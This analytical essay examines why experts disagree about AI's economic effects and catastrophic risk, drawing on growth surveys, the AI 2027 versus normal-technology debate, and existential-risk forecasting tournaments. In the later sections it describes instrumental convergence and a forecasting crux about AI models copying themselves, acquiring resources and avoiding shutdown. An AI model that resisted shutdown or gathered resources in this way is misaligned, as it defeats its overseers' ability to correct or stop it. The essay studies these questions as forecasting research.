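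Evidence from outside the survey also supports the finding of a small gap. In February 2026, economists on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the questions. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice the median in the main survey, but their median growth forecast up to 2030 was the same, at 2.5%.

### What the scenarios left open

The dates in the questions may also have kept the gap small. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, so it leaves out growth during 2030, when the most capable systems might arrive. Averaging over five years also hides late changes. If an economist expected 2.5% growth for four years and 10% in 2029, the average would be 4.0%, only 1.5 points higher than if growth had stayed at 2.5%.

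The second growth question covers 2045 to 2049, and neither question covers the 15 years in between, when rapid AI might have its largest effects. One economist reasoned that growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would slow once they had finished, so a boom from 2040 to 2045 would be over before the second period began. Someone with that view could expect an enormous boom and still forecast modest growth in both periods.

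The researchers' estimate that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 has the same weakness. To calculate it, they assumed that growth moves in a straight line between the two forecasts.

The answers about the 2040s are also hard to interpret because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in 2045. One economist wrote that the state of AI in 2030 sets a minimum for 2050 but is otherwise a poor guide to it. Another saw a substantial chance of an AI takeoff between 2030 and 2050 in any scenario, and so forecast high growth in all three.

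These two disagree with many of their colleagues about future AI, but the method counts the resulting gaps between forecasts as disagreement about AI's effects. Disagreement about effects accounts for 19% of the variance in forecasts of late-2040s growth among economists and 31% among AI experts. Disagreement about the 2030 scenario accounts for less than half a percent in both groups. These figures don't measure how much of the dispute is about economics, because people who agreed about AI in 2030 could still have disagreed about AI in 2045.

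The results up to 2030 avoid that problem, but they also hide some disagreement about capability. Economists disagreed far more about whether progress would be slow or moderate than about whether it would be rapid. A quarter gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The researchers collected full ranges only for the overall and rapid forecasts, so they merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario. Any disagreement over which of the two will happen therefore counts as disagreement about effects.

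The published figures allow a rough correction. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Given that gap and the spread of probabilities, disagreement about slow versus moderate progress would account for between 1% and 2% of the total variance, several times the published 0.3%. Disagreement about effects would shrink to about 14% or 15%, but that is still much larger, so the researchers' conclusion holds.

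Comparing two groups of economists also suggests that beliefs about AI matter somewhat more than 0.3% implies. Those who gave rapid progress an above-median chance forecast 2.6% growth up to 2030, and the rest forecast 2.2%. If growth forecasts differ by one point from one scenario to the next, a 13-percentage-point difference in the probability of rapid progress would explain only about 0.13 points of that 0.4-point gap. The rest may come from how the groups divided the remaining probability between slow and moderate progress, or from a general optimism that affects both their growth forecasts and the chance they give rapid progress. The two groups' forecasts overlap heavily.

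Some of the disagreement that the method attributes to AI's effects may have little to do with AI. About two-thirds of that disagreement, 10.5 of the 16.1 points, comes from forecasts for the merged slow and moderate scenario. Respondents explained those forecasts partly by tariffs, immigration, government debt and the chance of a recession. One superforecaster expected AI to have a minimal effect on growth apart from data centre construction. Such a forecaster could agree with an economist about AI and still disagree about growth in 2029.

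The remaining 5.6 points arise in the rapid scenario and are stronger evidence for the researchers' view. They are a small share of the total only because economists think rapid progress is unlikely. Within the rapid scenario, economists' central forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, compared with about 0.5 points otherwise. If rapid progress became certain, the disagreement about its effects would grow, though part of it might come from people picturing AI differently.

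Karger and colleagues acknowledge two problems with the scenarios. Each scenario mixes office and physical skills, and respondents may have pictured different levels of AI in the rapid scenario, from barely past its threshold to far beyond it. The researchers think neither problem explains much, because respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster progress in office skills and slower progress in robotics. This is reasonable evidence about the mix of skills, but it doesn't show how far beyond the threshold respondents imagined AI going.

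### Who answered and how the researchers handled the answers

Few people in the survey held extreme views about AI. The researchers invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, or about one in 40. They worked hard to draw up representative lists but could not control who replied. They acknowledge that their sample may leave out the people in the industry who expect the fastest progress, and that some insiders have published much higher growth forecasts than their AI experts gave. Cunningham's claim was largely about the gap between economists and such insiders, so a survey with few of them can't fully test it.

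The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowered the median forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. That half-point change is half of the effect the economists expected from rapid AI, so the headline figure is less precise than it looks.

Two choices in the survey's design probably drew the answers closer together. Respondents saw a chart of past growth beside each question, and the researchers suspect that some relied on it too heavily. The researchers also told respondents that an earlier group of 361 experts had, on average, given the rapid scenario a 22% probability, which could have made disagreement about the scenario look smaller.

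The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to stop a few outliers from dominating the variance. If ordinary growth is 2% or 3%, the cap limits the gap between scenarios to seven or eight points, so the ten-point gap in the illustration above could not have appeared in their analysis, even if many respondents had forecast it.

Finally, the researchers had to leave out some answers. They worked out each person's range for slow or moderate progress by subtracting the rapid forecast, weighted by its probability, from the overall forecast. For some people this gave a negative variance, which is impossible. That tends to happen when someone gives rapid progress a high probability, or expects it to change growth a lot, but gives a narrow range overall. Those are the people whose growth forecasts depend most on AI progress. For growth up to 2030, the researchers dropped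 7% of economists, 22% of AI experts and 38% of the public for this reason. This probably has little effect on the economists' results, but the comparable results for the other groups are less reliable.

The blogger Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the survey, wrote the most detailed criticism, *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). FRI is the Forecasting Research Institute, whose staff helped to run the survey. The post compares the results with the blogger's own answers to equivalent questions on another survey. The blogger gave rapid progress a 49% chance, more than any other superforecaster, and slow progress only 3%. The blogger's central forecast for growth between 2030 and 2050 was 32% a year.

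The blogger's case shows how the method can misclassify a dispute. If the blogger adopted a typical superforecaster's probabilities, giving rapid progress only a 13% chance, the 32% forecast would hardly change, because the blogger expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid. The method would therefore classify their disagreement as one about effects. But much of it is about what machines will be able to do in 2035 or 2040, a disagreement about capability that the 2030 scenarios don't cover.

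However, Bayesian Investor largely agrees with the researchers about the years up to 2030. The blogger finds it plausible that most of the disagreement with the median participant over that period is about how fast AI will spread through the economy, and expects the effects on growth to become obvious only around early 2030.

The blogger attributes the other forecasts to many participants imagining that AI would advance quickly until 2030 and then stop. One economist wrote that AI capabilities would level off at some point, but a few written explanations can't show how common the assumption was. The researchers listed 2,209 industry professionals and only 30 completed the survey, so the blogger also suspects that the AI company staff who agreed to take part were those who had seen the least impact from AI. Nobody knows whether the others would have given higher forecasts.

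The blogger's strongest objection concerns the distinction between capability and adoption. Economists who cited electrification were thinking of existing firms, which took decades to rebuild their factories around electricity. AI that could start and run companies on its own would not need to wait for existing firms to change. A forecast of how fast AI spreads would then partly be a forecast of what AI can do, and some of the disagreement about effects would be about capability. A commenter on the Karger and colleagues summary made a similar point about warehouses and farms built around robots from the start.

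The rapid scenario mentions AI agents that run companies as well as highly competent chief executives do. Economists still forecast 3.3% growth, either because they gave the idea little thought or because they expected other limits to matter more. For example, a company run entirely by AI would still have to wait for new power plants.

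## What people dispute after they agree on capabilities

In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists disagreed far more about what rapid AI progress would do than about how likely it was. Two people could agree on everything AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about how quickly firms will use it, how much the work that still needs humans will limit output, whether new jobs will replace lost ones, and how much a very intelligent machine could achieve.

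### How fast people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting people and organisations to use the product. They think each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve quickly.

Poor reliability can slow adoption because someone has to check the work. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, points out that people may need to check all of a model's output even if 99% of it is right. Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report. A model can write it instantly, but the analyst needs 40 minutes to check it, so the firm saves a third of the analyst's time. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the firm still saves only a third until a manager decides that nobody needs to check. Two people who agree on the error rate can disagree by years about when a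 bank or a hospital would make that decision.

Past failures give hospitals reason for caution. The software company Epic's sepsis detection tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which point a warning would be too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Legal liability also causes delay. AI Frontiers notes that American law doesn't clearly settle who pays when an algorithm misses a tumour.

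Firms may also have to reorganise before they benefit. Karger and colleagues' economists cited electrification, which hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories and change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

People who expect faster adoption reply that a profitable technology attracts money to remove the obstacles. Top lawyers can charge more than $1,000 an hour, so their clients have a strong incentive to use AI wherever they can. Unlike electricity, AI might also speed up its own adoption by handling compliance paperwork.

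The two sides disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people confuse the release of a product with its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, less than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, and use rose sharply. This history could support a sceptic, because hardly anyone used a powerful feature for almost a year, or an optimist, because one design change quickly raised its use.

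### How human work limits output

Bottlenecks can hold back a single team, just as they can hold back AI research and national growth. Suppose a software team can write 10 changes a week, review 13 and release 15. It ships 10, because writing is the slowest step. If AI raises writing to 28 changes a week, the team ships 13, because review is now the slowest step. Writing has risen by 180%, but output has risen by only 30%.

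The numbers in that example are invented, but *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured gains of the same size. The study covered more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers used Microsoft's usage records to help determine when each developer adopted autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside a person, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because people who don't appear to use AI today may be using it privately.

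| Stage of work | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work such as review. If we treat code and review as equally important and start both at 1, a single stage of such a model looks like this:

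output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code rises to 2.8 and review stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. If code becomes unlimited, output rises only to 1.26, so better coding tools can add almost nothing more. But if the team also doubles its review capacity, output rises to about 2.5. The team could do this by moving programmers from writing to reviewing, or by using AI that needs less supervision.

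People who expect faster growth can point out that autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, while all three kinds of tool raised them by 30%. People who expect slower growth can reply that the share of the gain that reached users did not increase. Releases rose about a quarter as much as commits did with autocomplete, and about a sixth as much with all three kinds of tool.

Even finished software needs people to use it. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had grown broadly since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

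The study was not randomised, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were becoming busier for other reasons. The researchers reduced that risk by matching developers on their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. They could not measure most of the software that companies write for their own use. They also warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so other industries may see different results.

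### Whether new jobs replace the old ones

Suppose AI lets each lawyer handle twice as many cases, and the price per case falls by half. A firm of 100 lawyers can keep them all busy only if clients bring twice as many cases. If demand rises by half, the firm needs 75 lawyers, and if demand triples, it needs 150. People who agree about what AI can do for a lawyer can therefore disagree about whether it creates legal jobs or destroys them.

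Tawil is unsure whether companies would sue twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. He quotes the economist David Autor, who thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless. Automation has cut employment in some cases and seems to have raised it in others. Mechanised looms put many thousands of British hand-weavers out of work in the early nineteenth century. But one study suggests that Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products.

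Customers who pay less for legal work have more money to spend elsewhere. The group Tawil calls the Excited expects much of that money to go to work where people value a human presence, such as therapy, hospitality and crafts. The Alarmed expect AI companies and the firms that use their products to keep much of the gain and spend it on more automation. They also worry that displaced workers won't be able to move into the new jobs quickly enough.

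The Excited have different forecasts of AI's capabilities. Market optimists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, tend to expect very capable AI that makes everyone richer and leads to new businesses. Conditional optimists, such as Autor, think good policy could produce job growth, and many of them expect AI to leave people with tasks that are hard to automate. Both groups could forecast more jobs, but if AI turned out more capable than expected, the market optimists' argument would be stronger and the conditional optimists' argument weaker.

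People also have less left to dispute when they agree that AI will be more capable. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz argues that a superintelligent AI would take a person's job and then the next job they moved to, unless that job specifically required a human. Someone who accepts that forecast can still expect plenty of work for people, but only if customers want people to do it even though machines could do it better. Better measurements of AI can't settle whether customers will want that.

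### How much more intelligence can achieve

Mowshowitz quotes Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, as saying that an "epistemic chasm" separates people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence from people like him, who don't. Lee questions how much even a mind much better than ours could get done.

Under one of Lee's older essays on Understanding AI, a commenter who appears to be Lee argues that a million AIs thinking 100 times faster than people could design a rocket quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Computer simulations rely on simplifying assumptions, which engineers need physical tests to check. The commenter also argues that much useful knowledge is spread among people in many organisations, who may not be able to put it into words. To collect it, an AI would have to question those people, and a company whose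 staff kept getting oddly specific questions from a stranger would tell them to stop answering.

One reader objected that engineers build skyscrapers to new designs without first watching prototypes collapse. A superintelligence would need some tests, but perhaps so few that it would stay well ahead of people.

Suppose a rocket takes ten rounds of one month's design and two months' building and testing, 30 months in total. If AI makes design instant, the project still takes 20 months. If AI also learns so much from each test that three rounds are enough, the project takes six months. Lee and his critic could agree that AI will design rockets instantly and still disagree about how many tests it would need.

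Mowshowitz replies that superintelligence needn't be omnipotent or omniscient to transform the world. He accepts that some things will take time and that particular methods have limits, but he objects to inferring from the existence of an upper limit that people are already close to it. He argues that an AI with every mental skill that any person has, running in many copies, faster and more cheaply, would outperform any person or organisation. If persuasion required a human face, the AI could speak through a person wearing an earpiece. He also disputes the claim that no amount of intelligence could turn lead into gold, saying that people did this in 2025, though at a prohibitive cost.

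His reply works against the view that some limit on AI must keep it ordinary, but it doesn't show how much AI could achieve on any particular task. Lee's examples mostly concern delay, and a delay of a few years might not matter much to someone thinking about the next fifty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance on these tasks because much of the remaining error is due to chance. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* also argues that there are limits to what intelligence can achieve in some domains.

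The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, answers that evolution shaped human abilities on the African savannah, where there was no pressure to become an ideal forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *AI as Normal Technology* that they were comparing AI with people who use tools, including AI, and not with unaided brains. Alexander could therefore be right that AI will forecast far better than any unaided person, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it won't do much better than a person with an AI assistant.

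### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. It presented the forecast as a dated story in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. He added that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives people specific claims to examine.

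Two weeks later, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but gradual, with people and organisations keeping control. They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking it. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because even an AI that improved its own design would face external obstacles, such as the need to learn from real users.

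In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the two sides together and drafted a joint essay. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other.

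Both sides define *strong AGI* as AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Their main agreement is that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Before strong AGI exists, people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks, and industries will hand work to AI gradually.

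They also agreed that AI would soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed only narrowly, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon.

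| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, as of November 2025 | Not soon |
| How would it arrive? | Progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research | Through slow learning from use in the real world |
| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
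| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI is close to automating AI research | Little about whole jobs, many of which people will do better than AI for at least 50 years |
| What if companies deploy strong AGI within a decade? | The world would not be normal | The world would not be normal |

This appears at first to support the view that the dispute is about capability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that deployment of strong AGI within a decade would mean the normal-technology view had failed, so they would have to give up their position if they expected strong AGI in the early 2030s. If the other three expected it only in the distant future, they would expect AI to remain fairly normal until then. By the swap test, exchanging forecasts would settle most of the argument.

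But what both sides agreed on already settles much of this dispute. They considered a world in which strong AGI had been developed and deployed, so they had already assumed that firms and governments would use it. Strong AGI, as defined, would also have abilities that help it overcome many obstacles to adoption. A system that adapts as well as the best people could learn a hospital's unwritten routines the way a new doctor does, without years of custom engineering.

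People are more likely to disagree about systems that fall short of the definition. Suppose in 2029 an AI passes every test a law firm gives it but needs months of adjustment before it is useful at each new firm. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen would probably expect that stage to be short, because AI researchers, more and more of them AIs, would fix the weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to last much longer. In AI as Normal Technology, they say impacts will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't count disappointing models as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

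They also think capability depends partly on adoption. In the joint essay, they argue that strong AGI will not come out of a laboratory, because AI must learn from the real world to reach that level, which limits the pace of progress. If so, slow adoption delays AI's capabilities as well as its effects. The remaining disagreement is therefore about both capability and adoption, and the two are linked by a claim about capability, namely how much real-world experience an AI needs to learn a new job.

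In response to that claim, a reader of the joint essay asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If AI can learn from 10, a firm could train it in an afternoon, and slow adoption would hold back progress much less. If it needs 10,000 from every firm, even enthusiastic customers would have to wait.

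Some of the shared predictions already look too cautious. Both sides expected that AI would still not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes how, by November 2026, AI had solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems and a mathematician working with Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The second result was not AI working independently, and the two sides may not have meant mathematics when they said science. They also expected that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. But Fable 5.2, which almost nobody would call strong AGI by their definition, spent eight days building its prototype operating system.

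These results are stronger evidence against the joint predictions than against Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument. Computers can check proofs, and doing so requires no licence, clinical trial or customer, so mathematics is one of the fields where AI needs the least feedback from the outside world. Williams, who counts Narayanan among the sceptics he takes seriously, thinks the strongest sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will change the world, not the direction of change.

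### Two ways to divide the dispute

In the spring of 2026, Tawil and AI Frontiers each tried to reduce long-running arguments to a few questions. Tawil identifies two core disputes about AI and work between the Alarmed, the Patient and the Excited. AI Frontiers lists three questions about growth.

| Kind of claim | Tawil on work | AI Frontiers on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How fast will AI improve? | Which jobs can AI automate? |
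| Adoption | How much do barriers slow its use? (part of the same dispute as capability) | Can the economy absorb what AI companies produce? |
| Effect on jobs | How strongly and how fast will AI create jobs? | No separate question |
| Effect on innovation | Part of the Alarmed's case for rapid progress | Can AI automate the discovery of new ideas? |

Tawil treats capability and adoption as one dispute, so the Patient include people with quite different views. Some think today's methods will not produce AI that can do complex jobs, some think AI will remain too unreliable, and some think firms will change slowly. If everyone accepted the Alarmed's forecast of capable and reliable AI, only the last of these arguments would remain. The Alarmed and the Excited could keep arguing much as before, since many market optimists already expect very capable AI.

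AI Frontiers separates doubts about what AI will be able to do from doubts about how the economy will respond. However, its claim of a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Korinek's is misleading because it compares a ten-year total with a single year's growth. On an annual basis, the gap is more than 200-fold. AI Frontiers attributes this gap to a disagreement about which tasks AI will be able to do, so it belongs under capability.

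People who agree that AI could do all of a scientist's desk work could still disagree about how the resulting innovation would affect economic growth. Some economists expect a *level effect*, in which AI makes the economy richer once and growth then returns to its old rate. For example, an economy that normally grows at 2% and becomes an extra 20% larger over a decade would grow at about 3.9% until the gain was complete. Others expect growth itself to keep rising. In an AI Frontiers illustration, it rises from 2% in the first year to 8% in the fifth and 25% in the tenth. The outcome depends on whether the number of AI systems doing research grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

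## Why experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, informally called p(doom), vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. If Mowshowitz is right that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about capability, people with low estimates should mostly expect weak AI and people with high estimates should expect very powerful AI.

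The answers also depend on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, the median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. When the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question, the median was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event probably worry more than most, and AI had improved a great deal between the two surveys.

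### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people forecast disasters and tried to persuade each other. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in relevant fields. The institute's post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median forecasts for all causes combined, and a later institute report gives their median forecasts for AI.

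| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Neither group changed its view much after four months of discussion, even with rewards for sharing persuasive arguments. Yet the two groups often agreed about AI in the near future. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, a modest difference compared with their disagreement about extinction. AI reached that standard in 2025.

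Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be proved wrong. That may be part of the explanation, but the pattern could also come from consistent reasoning. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in the 2030s would forecast ordinary progress until then and enormous change afterwards.

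### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers doubted that the tournament had tested the arguments properly. Scott Alexander, who put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% in Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

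The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety specialists and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and held moderated one-to-one calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

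The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' final forecasts still didn't overlap, since the sceptics' highest was 2% and the concerned group's lowest was 2.4%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

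The strict definition of catastrophe wasn't the main reason the two groups disagreed either. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the concerned group's median forecast was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap: the groups didn't understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things after 2030, or disagreed about how to reason about the future in general.

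Misunderstanding explained little of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Both knew that the sceptics thought too many things would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. They also knew that the concerned group feared fast progress, careless competition between companies, and *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with almost any goal will try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The researchers call this moderate evidence in one part of their report and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can summarise an argument accurately without thinking through its consequences. But the sceptics had worked on the project for a median of 80 hours, so unfamiliarity is no longer a good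 explanation for their low forecasts.

### How to score a crux

To test whether expectations for 2030 explained the gap, the researchers and participants collected about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. For each, they gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of existential risk if it did. The researchers could then calculate the estimate if it didn't, because the two must average out to the person's current view:

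current risk = P(crux) × risk if it happens + (1 − P(crux)) × risk if it doesn't

In the report's example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The *value of information* measures how much the person expects to learn from the answer. It uses a standard formula for the uncertainty in a probability p, which is zero at 0% and 100% and greatest at 50%:

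uncertainty = −p × log₁₀(p) − (1 − p) × log₁₀(1 − p)

| Situation | Estimated risk | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 25% | 0.244 |
| The crux happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 0.101 |
| The crux doesn't happen (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.264 |

The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231. Learning the answer therefore removes about 0.013 of the original 0.244, or 5%, whereas learning whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. The reduction is small because the outcome that could cut someone's estimate by three-quarters probably won't happen. If it doesn't, the person's estimate moves less than five points and they end up slightly less certain.

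This example is roughly in line with the concerned participants' results. The researchers took each person's single most informative question, and the median score was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

People can learn a lot from the answer to a question without coming closer to agreement, so the researchers also calculated a *value of discrimination*, which measures how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. The best question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

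The researchers illustrate it with the pair whose score was the median of all 121 possible pairings, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

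The researchers combined the two probabilities of the crux into one, 22%, by averaging the odds geometrically. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Resolving the best crux would close about one point of the 22.7-point gap. The report puts the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

Blake's risk estimate barely changes with the answer, so almost all of the change in the gap comes from Yael's. Yael's 22.9% already allows for both possible answers, and by Yael's own probabilities the gap should stay the same on average. In the calculation, the gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the dangerous abilities are less likely than Yael does. If Yael adopted Blake's 15% probability for those abilities, Yael's risk estimate would fall to 21.1%, and if Blake adopted Yael's 31.5%, Blake's estimate would stay at about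 0.20%. By the swap test, this difference in capability forecasts explains at most 8% of their dispute.

The agreement would also probably come from good news, with Yael worrying a little less if METR found none of the abilities by 2030. If METR did find them, Blake and Yael would disagree more than they do now.

Several features of the exercise kept such scores low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise their estimate to 1%, so sceptics' expected changes had to be tiny. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. The researchers also scored each question separately and never asked what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which might close much more of the gap than any one event.

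### The capabilities they agreed about

The groups' forecasts for 2030 differed more on dangerous behaviour than on ordinary skills. The medians in the table come from different people in each column, so they don't combine exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI meets a set standard of coding | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
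| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |
| Computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| METR finds AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.00% |

The sceptics were more optimistic than the other group about AI's abilities in coding and mathematics. Economists argue a lot about economic growth, but the median person on each side would not change their risk estimate based on whether growth reached 4%, partly because the United States has had such growth before without advanced AI.

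The groups disagreed most on questions that combined ability with independence, such as the METR question. Whether that counts as a disagreement about capability depends on how one classifies avoiding shutdown. An AI needs certain skills to avoid shutdown, but the concerned group also expected AI systems to want to avoid it, which is a separate claim.

### After 2030

The groups' expectations for later decades explained more. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main drivers of the dispute:

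- how long it will take for AI to far exceed people in every relevant domain
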